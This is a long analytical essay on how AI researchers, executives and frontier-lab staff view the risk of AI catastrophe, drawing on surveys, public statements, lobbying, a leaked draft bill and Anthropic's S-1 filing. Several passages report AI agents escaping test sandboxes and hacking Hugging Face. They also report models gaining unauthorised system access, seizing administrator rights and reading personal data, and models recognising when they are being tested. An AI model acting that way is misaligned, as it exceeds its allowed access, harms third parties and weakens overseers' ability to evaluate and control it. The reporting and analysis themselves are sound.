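Not all researchers who think AI could cause a disaster want to slow it down. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed more slowly around the world. Another 34% chose faster development, and 29% chose the current pace. The share who wanted it to go much slower rose from 5% to 9%.

These answers are compatible with the finding that 51% gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. A researcher might accept that risk because she expects AI to cure diseases, or think the danger depends on how carefully companies work and little on how fast. Someone who gives a 2% chance might still want a slower pace because of job losses. Answers to a policy question therefore reflect values and beliefs about what would work, as well as fear.

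Support for more safety research is much wider. In the 2024 survey, 72% of respondents wanted more of it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey thought AI safety should have a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. But the earlier survey's description of safety was broad, covering work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. An engineer could support such work out of concern about chatbots giving bad medical advice, without thinking that AI might kill everyone.

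Researchers seem even less worried about extinction when asked to name their greatest concern. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and let them answer in their own words. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The team's own summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, plays down the idea that researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

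This is consistent with AI Impacts' results. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will end human control of the future, probably decades from now, and also think it nearly certain that fake videos will damage the next election. If the UCL team asks what worries her most, she may well answer fake videos. AI Impacts would count her among the 51%, while the UCL team would count her among the 97% who named something else.

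AI Impacts found a similar ranking when it asked how concerning various scenarios were over the next 30 years. The spread of false information was a substantial or extreme concern for 83% of respondents, large-scale manipulation of public opinion for 77%, and powerful AI with badly chosen goals for 46%. The last figure is still far higher than the 3% in the UCL survey.

Some researchers may also answer these questions without knowing the main arguments about AI risk. In a 2025 survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running.

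The least concerned experts in that survey were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them. An expert may also have rejected an argument without knowing its technical name. Still, the result suggests that some of the unconcerned experts haven't looked closely at the case for concern.

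### What counts as a catastrophe

Some surveys ask about disasters far smaller than extinction. In late 2025, researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 international experts to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that for 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% if efforts to reduce the risks stayed as they were.

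The organisers' examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and an AI-assisted cyberattack could do as much without killing anyone. An expert could therefore give a 20% chance of such a catastrophe within five years and still think that AI will almost certainly never cause human extinction.

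Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear* gives figures for the most dangerous categories. With efforts to reduce the risks, the experts saw a 12% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities and a 12% chance of one from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm. Without those efforts, both figures rose above 20%. The two figures can't be added together because an attack with an engineered virus could belong to both categories.

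The Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks the accuracy of expert predictions, sets a much higher threshold, asking about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*. That would be about 800 million people, which is 800 times the deaths in the MIT and Queensland example but still far from extinction.

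The Delphi panel is also weaker evidence than a random sample of how common a view is. Organisers have to recruit people who will answer detailed questions several times, and experts who think the subject is overblown have little reason to take part. The method is better suited to comparing risks. The five risks the panel considered most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

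### A worried minority and a relaxed majority

Reports that many AI researchers fear a disaster and reports that most of them are relaxed can both be accurate. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, about a quarter of respondents put the chance of a disaster at 25% or more, and about half put it below 10%. Worried researchers are a minority of respondents if being worried means giving at least 25%, but about half if it means giving at least 10%.

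People can also fear a disaster and still expect AI to turn out well. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly two-thirds thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect to be good, and 29% expected it to be bad. If everyone answered both questions, at least a tenth of the researchers found the danger plausible and still expected a good outcome. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow down developing the most advanced systems. With only 103 respondents, chance alone could put each of these figures off by about ten percentage points.

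An average can also hide deep disagreement. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the chance between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group believed nobody knew enough to give an estimate.

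People in this last group have to either skip survey questions that require a percentage or give a number they don't believe in.

### Chief executives

The best-known poll of executives is now more than three years old, and most of the people it covered were not AI insiders. In June 2023 Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale management professor, surveyed 119 chief executives at an online meeting he organised. They included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, and leaders of technology, pharmaceutical, media and manufacturing companies. Egan reports in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 34% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years and 8% said within five. The other 58% said this could never happen and they were not worried.

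The word "could" makes these results hard to compare with the researchers' estimates. An executive can truthfully say that disaster could happen whether they think it is likely or see only a one-in-a-thousand chance. The 42% who said AI could destroy humanity might therefore have been less worried on average than the researchers in that year's AI Impacts survey, whose median estimate was 5%.

The answer choices were also crude. An executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in 30 years had no suitable option. An executive who thought the danger was real but too unlikely to worry about also had none, because a single answer combined "never" with not being worried.

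Sonnenfeld also asked whether people were overstating the potential for an AI catastrophe, and 58% of the executives said no. If all 119 answered both questions, at least 16% said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that people were not overstating the potential for catastrophe. Some may have had a smaller disaster in mind for one of the questions, and others may have answered quickly without noticing that their answers seemed to conflict. Either way, the poll is weak evidence of what these executives believed. It also came weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, when the subject was heavily covered in the news.

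The executives agreed much more about the benefits. Only 13% thought people were overstating the opportunities from AI, so many of those who believed it could destroy humanity must also have expected it to be very good for business.

Nobody appears to have polled the heads of AI companies in the same way. Axios reporters say that they privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that nearly all name a deadly engineered pathogen that spreads too quickly to stop. Axios calls this scenario plausible but not likely. The answers suggest that AI leaders privately worry about mass death, but they don't show how likely the leaders think it is. A leader who names a pathogen may also fear losing control of AI, since Axios asks only for the greatest worry. Readers also can't check how many people Axios asked, or whether the leaders expected their answers to be published.

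### Employees of frontier labs

There is no representative survey of lab employees, so journalists and campaigners often cite petitions. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on one petition, Pacing the Frontier, a day after it was published. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, later reported 1,224 signatories from frontier companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

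The 1,224 signatures show that concern extends well beyond a few dissidents, but not what share of employees are concerned. If the labs together employed 10,000 people, the signers would be about 12% of the staff, and if they employed 40,000, about 3%. The share also depends on whether salespeople and lawyers are counted as staff. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the statement or worried about their jobs, and some signers may think a catastrophe is unlikely.

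Interviews can show why people are worried, but they are no better than surveys for estimating how many are. The Attack Surface summarises interviews with 25 people, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They feared that AI could improve much faster than people's ability to oversee it. They were comparing risks, so this doesn't mean that 80% of them expect a disaster.

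The people in Palisade's filmed interviews gave higher estimates than most researchers in AI Impacts' surveys. According to Smartmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Only 26% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Most people who agreed to be filmed had something they wanted to say, so Irving's estimate may be unusual even among lab employees.

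The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey of staff at six frontier labs could provide better evidence. In June 2026 the initiative was still recruiting participants and had not released any results, though it promised to publish a report. It developed the questionnaire with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it.

AIWI's survey is likely to reveal more about why lab employees stay silent than about what they believe. Even if many employees respond, it may not show how many fear a catastrophe, because it asks whether they know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how their companies assess concerns and where employees can report them. An employee could know of several ignored safety problems without thinking that AI might end civilisation, or could fear extinction without having a specific problem at work to report.

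## What companies tell the public, lawmakers and investors

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said publicly that AI could do catastrophic harm, while the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have mostly played the danger down. The industry as a whole has not hidden the possibility of disaster, but how plainly its leaders discuss it varies greatly by company, audience and year.

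### The record by company

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, tracks how openly AI companies communicate about extreme risks in an indicator it updated in November 2025. Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, has collected technology executives' statements on the subject up to 2024. The table draws on both, and on two accounts from September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* and Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It gives each speaker's role at the time.

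| Company | Speaker | Date | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | September 2026 | Even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade is "unacceptable" | Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | September 2026 | "There are real dangers", and a bad outcome is very likely if people build AI in the wrong way | CBS News |
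| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | February 2025 | "The biggest risk could be missing out" | Future of Life Institute |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, chief executive | 2025 | AI, like nuclear energy, "could also be terribly destructive" | Future of Life Institute |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chief executive | February 2023 | Runaway AI, "if it happens, it's a real problem" | Lovely |
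| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | April 2024 | Nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk | Lovely |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, executive chair | December 2023 | Powerful AI tools are much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it | Lovely |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | November 2023 | He has never worried about the technology, because "all it's doing is processing data" | Lovely |
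| xAI | Elon Musk, chief executive | November 2025 | In the long run AI will be in charge, "not humans" | Future of Life Institute |

Andy Jassy had replaced Bezos as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, so Bezos was not speaking in that role. Musk made xAI part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026 under the name SpaceXAI, according to The Insider's *SpaceX в проспекте IPO показала убыток в $2,47 млрд от ИИ* (2026).

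The statements from Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are about three years old or older. They came long before the summer of 2026, when AI agents from several labs broke out of their test environments, so they are a poor guide to what the speakers think now.

Nadella and Huang were also harder to classify than single quotations suggest. Nadella said that the way to deal with runaway AI was to prevent it, starting with uses in which humans are "unambiguously, unquestionably" in charge. Four months later he said he was not at all worried about AGI. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven, but the same New Yorker profile reports that he told an audience no AI should learn without a human in the loop, presumably because he saw some risk in it.

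The Future of Life Institute found that the leaders of Google's AI lab DeepMind regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while Google's own leaders do not. Hassabis has compared the risks to climate change and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Pichai made his remark about missing out to politicians and other executives at an AI summit in Paris.

The two men do differ, but less sharply than this contrast suggests. In April 2023 Pichai told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. Few viewers are likely to have noticed, because CBS put most of the interview behind a paywall and added a voice-over that made the remark sound like a comment on fake images. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) examined industry leaders' warnings about the end of humanity. According to the Russian outlet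 Holod, Axios reported that Pichai called the chance of this "pretty high". Pichai seems willing to acknowledge the danger in an interview, but less inclined to bring it up himself.

Meta's leaders have argued most strongly against fears that AI could cause human extinction. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until he left the company, called such concerns "complete B.S." in 2024. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, compared them to a moral panic. Zuckerberg was less dismissive that year. He called deception by AI systems a "longer-term theoretical" risk, but said that he stayed up at night worrying about an untrustworthy government or company getting very powerful AI, and that concern about bioweapons made sense. By July 2026, Meta's new chief scientist had signed Pacing the Frontier, so LeCun's view can no longer be taken as Meta's.

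The indicator measures what companies say, which is weak evidence of what they believe. xAI as a company publishes nothing about extreme risks, although Musk has warned about them since 2014. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had also said very little when the institute first assessed it, but Reuters had reported that Beijing told the company not to speak to the media without approval. The institute also has an interest in the results, because it campaigns against superintelligence. When Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, signed the institute's own call for a ban, the institute counted this as evidence that Z.ai was engaging with the subject.

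### How Altman's wording changed

Altman's public statements became more reassuring between 2023 and 2025, and then more alarming again. In January 2023 he said the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". In a blog post that year, he wrote that OpenAI would proceed as if the risks were existential.

Altman testified before the Senate in May 2023 and urged lawmakers to license advanced AI and require external audits. Lovely points out that when asked under oath about his worst fears, Altman did not mention extinction. He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction the same month, so the omission was not a denial, but he chose a milder answer for senators than he had given in January.

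By November Altman was telling an audience in San Francisco that "current models are fine" and probably would not need heavy regulation for the next couple of generations. In a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, the only risk he named was the effect on jobs, and he played that down. That December a Fox News interviewer asked him what would happen if an AI decided to take over. He answered that the internet was already smarter than any one person, and that people were good at working with tools and institutions more capable than themselves.

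In May 2025 Sam Altman told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. This reversed his advice to Congress less than two years earlier, when he had recommended licensing. His essay *The Gentle Singularity*, also from 2025, predicted that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable".

Altman had some grounds for saying he had been consistent. In May 2023 the software company Humanloop published a summary of a conversation in which he supported regulating future models but thought it would be a big mistake to regulate existing ones. Humanloop later took it down at OpenAI's request. If that was always his view, he reversed himself less than the two hearings suggest. But by 2025 some of those future models had arrived, and he was still arguing against approval.

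OpenAI's tone had become more serious by November 2025, when it called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down. In late July 2026, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early September, he and other OpenAI leaders said AI was entering a frightening phase that people might not be able to control. Later that month, he called a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable and said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, partly for safety reasons.

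Lovely connects the period when Altman was reassuring about AI risk with OpenAI's approach to profitability and Altman's growing power. The timing fits, but Altman may also have changed his mind. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-4 for 21 months without a catastrophe. He began to express alarm again after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. He called the hack the most severe event the company had seen.

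His decision to keep OpenAI off the stock market for the rest of 2026 is weak evidence that he fears extinction. An index of semiconductor shares had fallen 29% between late June and late July, so a chief executive without that fear might also have chosen to wait.

### Amodei's accusation

In an interview that CBS News broadcast on 13 September 2026, Amodei said "for too long the industry lied to people" about AI having risks. The interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, had asked him what he would say to someone at home who uses Claude or ChatGPT and is afraid.

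Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) gives a fuller version of Amodei's answer. He added that the aim had been to present the technology as positively as possible. He said Anthropic had never done this but too much of the industry had. He was accusing his competitors, although Infobae's headline calls the remark an admission.

He named no company and no false statement. Someone is lying only if he disbelieves what he is saying, and Huang and LeCun may have believed what they said. The accusation better fits leaders who have acknowledged the danger on one occasion and left it out on another, as Pichai and Altman have, though leaving something out is not the same as lying about it.

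Amodei has also varied his emphasis. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, including through wars and deliberate misuse as well as failures of the AI itself. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go. When an interviewer asked for his estimate again the next month, he said he had never liked the term p(doom) and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". In September 2026 he told CBS that the speed of progress was "a warning sign that we need to slow down".

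Lovely considered Amodei the most sincerely worried of the executives he covered, apart from Musk, so he found Amodei's more optimistic tone in 2024 striking. In a July 2025 podcast covered by Fortune (2025), Amodei said it made him very angry when people called him a doomer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he insisted he had given about equal weight to risks and benefits.

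That same month, Fortune (2026) noted that both he and Altman had softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares. Within weeks, both were also calling for AI development to slow down, which the prospect of selling shares can't explain. They may have become less worried about jobs and more worried about losing control of AI.

### What lawmakers hear

A company can support regulation in general and oppose most of the bills that would introduce it. In 2023, while Altman was asking Congress to regulate AI, OpenAI's partner Microsoft was lobbying, unsuccessfully, to keep models like the one behind ChatGPT out of the European Union's AI Act. Altman also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if the rules became too burdensome, but quickly withdrew the threat.

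In September 2026, New York state legislator Alex Bores wrote that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required third-party audits. That month, OpenAI representatives were telling reporters that independent auditors should check the labs if the government would not regulate them.

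These positions are compatible if OpenAI wants auditors but does not want states to impose them. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal centre that tests AI models, objected that the companies were writing their own auditing standards instead of asking for more oversight from the centre. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

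Anthropic has presented itself as the exception. Amodei warned senators in July 2023 that AI could help people create biological weapons within two to three years. The company has since argued for export limits on sensitive technology and transparency rules for AI developers. Axios called Anthropic an outlier because others in the industry had funded political groups that oppose a patchwork of state rules. One of these groups, Leading the Future, had raised more than $125 million from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, the investment firm a16z and others.

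Amodei tells the public that outside evaluators are like food inspectors and that a legally required "kill switch" for dangerous AI might be a good idea. He told CBS that he was uncomfortable with a private company building this technology and would prefer some form of joint oversight by democratic governments.

Anthropic had been privately circulating a draft federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, went through the bill's terms and concluded that the bill would make a reckless AI company extremely hard to stop.

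Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a specific court in Washington. The government would have to show that the risk was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the regulator. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again.

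The word "imminent" could matter a great deal. The draft required the risk to be "present or impending", and Wiblin thought it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would qualify. A judge might decide that even the risk Hubinger estimated, more than 10% within a decade, was too uncertain or too distant to justify stopping a model.

The draft would also have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. According to Wiblin, this would have cancelled most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Another clause listed halting a dangerous model among the powers that states would lose. The drafters had not connected this clause to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would have kept that power under the text as written. Wiblin suspected the drafters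 meant to take it away.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. Wiblin replied that states would still have no power to stop a model themselves.

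The draft would create a federal power designed specifically for stopping dangerous AI, which the government does not have now, so it does not prove that Anthropic's public warnings are insincere. Anthropic also had reason to fear giving the White House wide discretion. In February 2026 Donald Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal court found in August that the government had retaliated against the company, though an appeals panel upheld one of the government's measures in September.

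Wiblin accepted that Anthropic had reason to fear the administration but thought it had chosen the wrong remedy. If the company's main fear was a hostile president, it could have left the power to stop AI development with the states, or also let state attorneys general bring cases to the Washington court. Either change would protect Anthropic from a vindictive Commerce Secretary and make it easier to stop a dangerous project, including one of Anthropic's own. If the company refuses both changes in the rewritten bill, it will be harder to believe that fear of the president explains the draft.

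### Planning for a major incident

Many industry insiders expect a major incident within six to twelve months, according to the same October 2026 Axios report on executives' private planning for a public revolt, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). They think it would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water.

Other news sites softened some of the claims in Axios's report and strengthened others. Axios wrote that many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* says that some researchers and executives consider one a serious possibility. Digital Trends wrote that rogue AI agents had hit two South Korean banks, but Axios had described a human hacker who allegedly used AI tools. Anthropic declined to comment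 on the Axios report.

Most of what the executives reportedly fear was already public. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Amodei warned in September that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. An earlier article, Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, cited a report in The Economist that AI executives feared a disaster that would turn the public against their technology, as Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power.

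The companies had said less about their political plans. According to Axios, executives thought that regulation had no chance of passing at the time, and were trying to educate members of Congress in order to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. They assumed that Democrats would move quickly to restrict AI after the midterm elections. This approach would make sense both for a company that sincerely expected a disaster and wanted good laws ready in advance, and for one that mainly wanted to protect its business by helping to write them.

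The report is evidence that some executives take the risk of a large cyberattack seriously. It is much weaker evidence that they worry about extinction, since even a long power cut would leave most people alive.

### What the law makes companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The S-1 must describe the investment's material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. These descriptions are called risk factors.

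If an S-1 misstates a material fact, or omits one that it should have included, people who bought the shares can sue the company, everyone who signed the document, the directors and the banks that managed the sale. Under the Securities Act of 1933, they do not have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them. Clear warnings help companies in court when an optimistic forecast turns out to be wrong.

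Lawyers therefore have good reason to include dangers that they think are very unlikely. Suppose they see a one in 1,000 chance that some danger will lead to $10 billion in claims because the company failed to mention it. The expected cost of leaving it out is:

$10 billion × 0.001 = $10 million

A company has almost nothing to lose by adding another paragraph to the risk section of a filing. The SEC discourages risk factors that could apply to any company, but lawyers worry much more about omitting a risk than about boring the reader. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

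This reasoning works for cyberattacks and lawsuits but not for extinction, which would leave no shareholders to sue. Anthropic had a different legal reason to mention extinction, because Amodei, Hubinger and others had already said publicly that AI might kill everyone. If the company had left the risk out of its S-1 and a smaller accident or a strict new law later caused the share price to fall, investors could have quoted those remarks and asked why it had omitted such a serious concern.

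The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic had for five years been able to talk about existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that the company would now have to put its view in a document signed by its officers and directors. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

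### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June 2026 and published the document on 26 October. In it, the company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponized it, or if it operated with a high degree of autonomy. The risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages.

The content of the risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing is much better evidence of what its founders believe about AI risk than the length of those warnings. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in the filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400, which doesn't suggest that its founders fear a global catastrophe. Many of Anthropic's pages concern ordinary business problems, such as its dependence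 on Taiwanese chips and, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes, the possibility of a political backlash.

The sentence about existential risk is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Like the 2023 poll of chief executives, it describes a disaster as possible but gives no estimate of how likely one is. The leaders had also already said the same thing in public, and they had legal reasons to repeat it.

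Nolan reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that people "within our organization" share the concern. This is more useful because it is a claim about what employees think, and Anthropic could face legal trouble if it were false. It is consistent with what Hubinger, Marks and Coxon have said under their own names, but it does not show how many employees are worried or how likely they think a catastrophe is.

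The filing also makes specific admissions that a company would be unlikely to invent. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator rights, then changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight.

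Anthropic also wrote that its models may recognise when researchers are testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It said that models do a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a flawed model could undermine the work meant to catch its flaws. These admissions strongly suggest that the company does not see the danger as pure science fiction, but an engineer could accept all of them and still think that extinction is extremely unlikely.

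Anthropic's message to investors about speed is hard to reconcile with Amodei's message to the public, though the two are less contradictory than they sound. In September, Amodei said that AI development needed to slow down. In a draft of the S-1 that Reuters saw that month, the company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". After Amodei's remarks sent technology shares down, he and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less. Amodei had also told CBS that he did not mean Anthropic would stop releasing more advanced models, only that it should test each generation properly. Someone who heard only "slow down" would probably have expected a bigger change of pace.

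The draft gave no figure for safety spending. Such a figure would have been better evidence of concern than any warning. Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July. That share sounds low for a company worried about extinction, though some safety work needs many researchers and very little computing power.

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects instead that Anthropic's filing counts harm to other people only where it might cost shareholders money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against the public's, and he wants it to publish a second document on the risks to everyone else. He has a stake in the idea, since he runs a register of 103 AI risks that could supply the contents. But he is right about the filing's focus, because the law requires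 an S-1 to explain how a disaster would affect the investment. Even a company whose staff were terrified of human extinction would describe it there as a threat to the business.

### SpaceX's filing

SpaceX, with Musk as chief executive, filed its S-1 on 20 May 2026 and gave about 38 pages of it to risk factors. AI was a large part of its business by then, and its AI division had lost $2.47 billion in the first three months of the year.

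Musk had promised a self-growing city on the Moon and a million satellites to serve as AI data centres. In the S-1, SpaceX warned that its plans for computing in orbit and industry on other worlds "may not achieve commercial viability". Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* took this as a sign that the company doubts its own promises, but Musk may fully believe in the Moon city. His lawyers would have insisted on the warning either way, just as Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted theirs whether or not Amodei was worried.

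The absence of a warning is also weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in its risk factors. If she is right, SpaceX's risk factors five months earlier did not go as far, even though Musk had told senators in 2023 that there was some chance AI "will kill us all" and in 2024 had put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%.

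## Silence that reflects disbelief

Many insiders say nothing about an AI catastrophe because they do not expect one. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster below 10%, so disbelief, or at most mild concern, could explain much of the silence. Other insiders think the danger is real but decades away, and some do not think it is their place to judge. For example, an engineer who maintains a lab's billing system may leave questions about extinction to the safety team. Yann LeCun, in TVN24's *Nie zniszczy świata ani rynku pracy*, similarly wants chief executives to leave forecasts about jobs to economists.

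Insiders who keep quiet because they don't believe in the risk aren't hiding anything. They rarely explain themselves, so the arguments of public sceptics are the best guide to what they may be thinking.

### The sceptics' arguments

LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will never reach human-level intelligence. In a May 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, he said that they cannot predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or model the messy physical world. His alternative, JEPA, learns an abstract representation of a situation and predicts how that representation will change, while an LLM predicts the next piece of text. If he is right, the leading labs' current approach will fall well short of superintelligence.

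The main reply to LeCun's argument is that AI could be dangerous without understanding the world as people do. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). That is a large exception, because an AI would need those skills to attack computer networks or speed up AI research. His argument also applies only to LLMs, so if JEPA succeeds where they fail, he will need other reasons to think it is safe.

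LeCun also says in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that there is "no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over". He thinks the desire to dominate comes from being a social species with hierarchies, which an AI is not. Worried researchers reply that an AI could seek power as a step towards some other goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. According to Goldman (2026), Yoshua Bengio was particularly alarmed by AI self-preservation and deception, though by January 2026 his own research had made him much more hopeful.

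Both sides of the debate over AI risk can cite the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. LeCun says in Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that the agents did exactly what people had asked. He blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and calls such incidents totally preventable. A worried researcher could accept all of this and be more alarmed, because the agents broke into another company while carrying out a task, without trying to dominate anyone.

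LeCun also expects engineers to make AI safe by design. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his proposal for systems that pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails, which would make the risk of major harm as small as it is in flying. But aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, and nobody would be left to investigate human extinction. Nobody has yet shown how to write reliable guardrails for a system cleverer than its designers. Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. LeCun says many labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which makes it harder to trust them with other safety engineering.

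His best answer is that AI advances gradually, in many fields at once, so no all-powerful system will appear overnight. Small failures would then come first, and engineers could learn from them as they did from crashes. This argument is strong unless AI greatly accelerates its own development, as many lab researchers now fear it will.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, mostly attacks forecasts of AI catastrophe. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, he puts the chance that the world ends in 2030 at 0%. Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang replied that this estimate was "not grounded on science" and that the track record of AI doomers was "literally horrible", as Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions*.

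Hinton partly agrees, and told CNN that such estimates are a "wild guess". But Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026) reports that he also argues nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before. If so, Huang has no better basis for 0% than Hinton has for 10%. The track record is a fair reason to distrust people who name dates, but a poor reason to dismiss the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction.

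The difference between zero and very unlikely matters because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, which would justify a lot of precaution. A sceptic can fairly respond that anyone free to invent the probability can justify almost anything this way.

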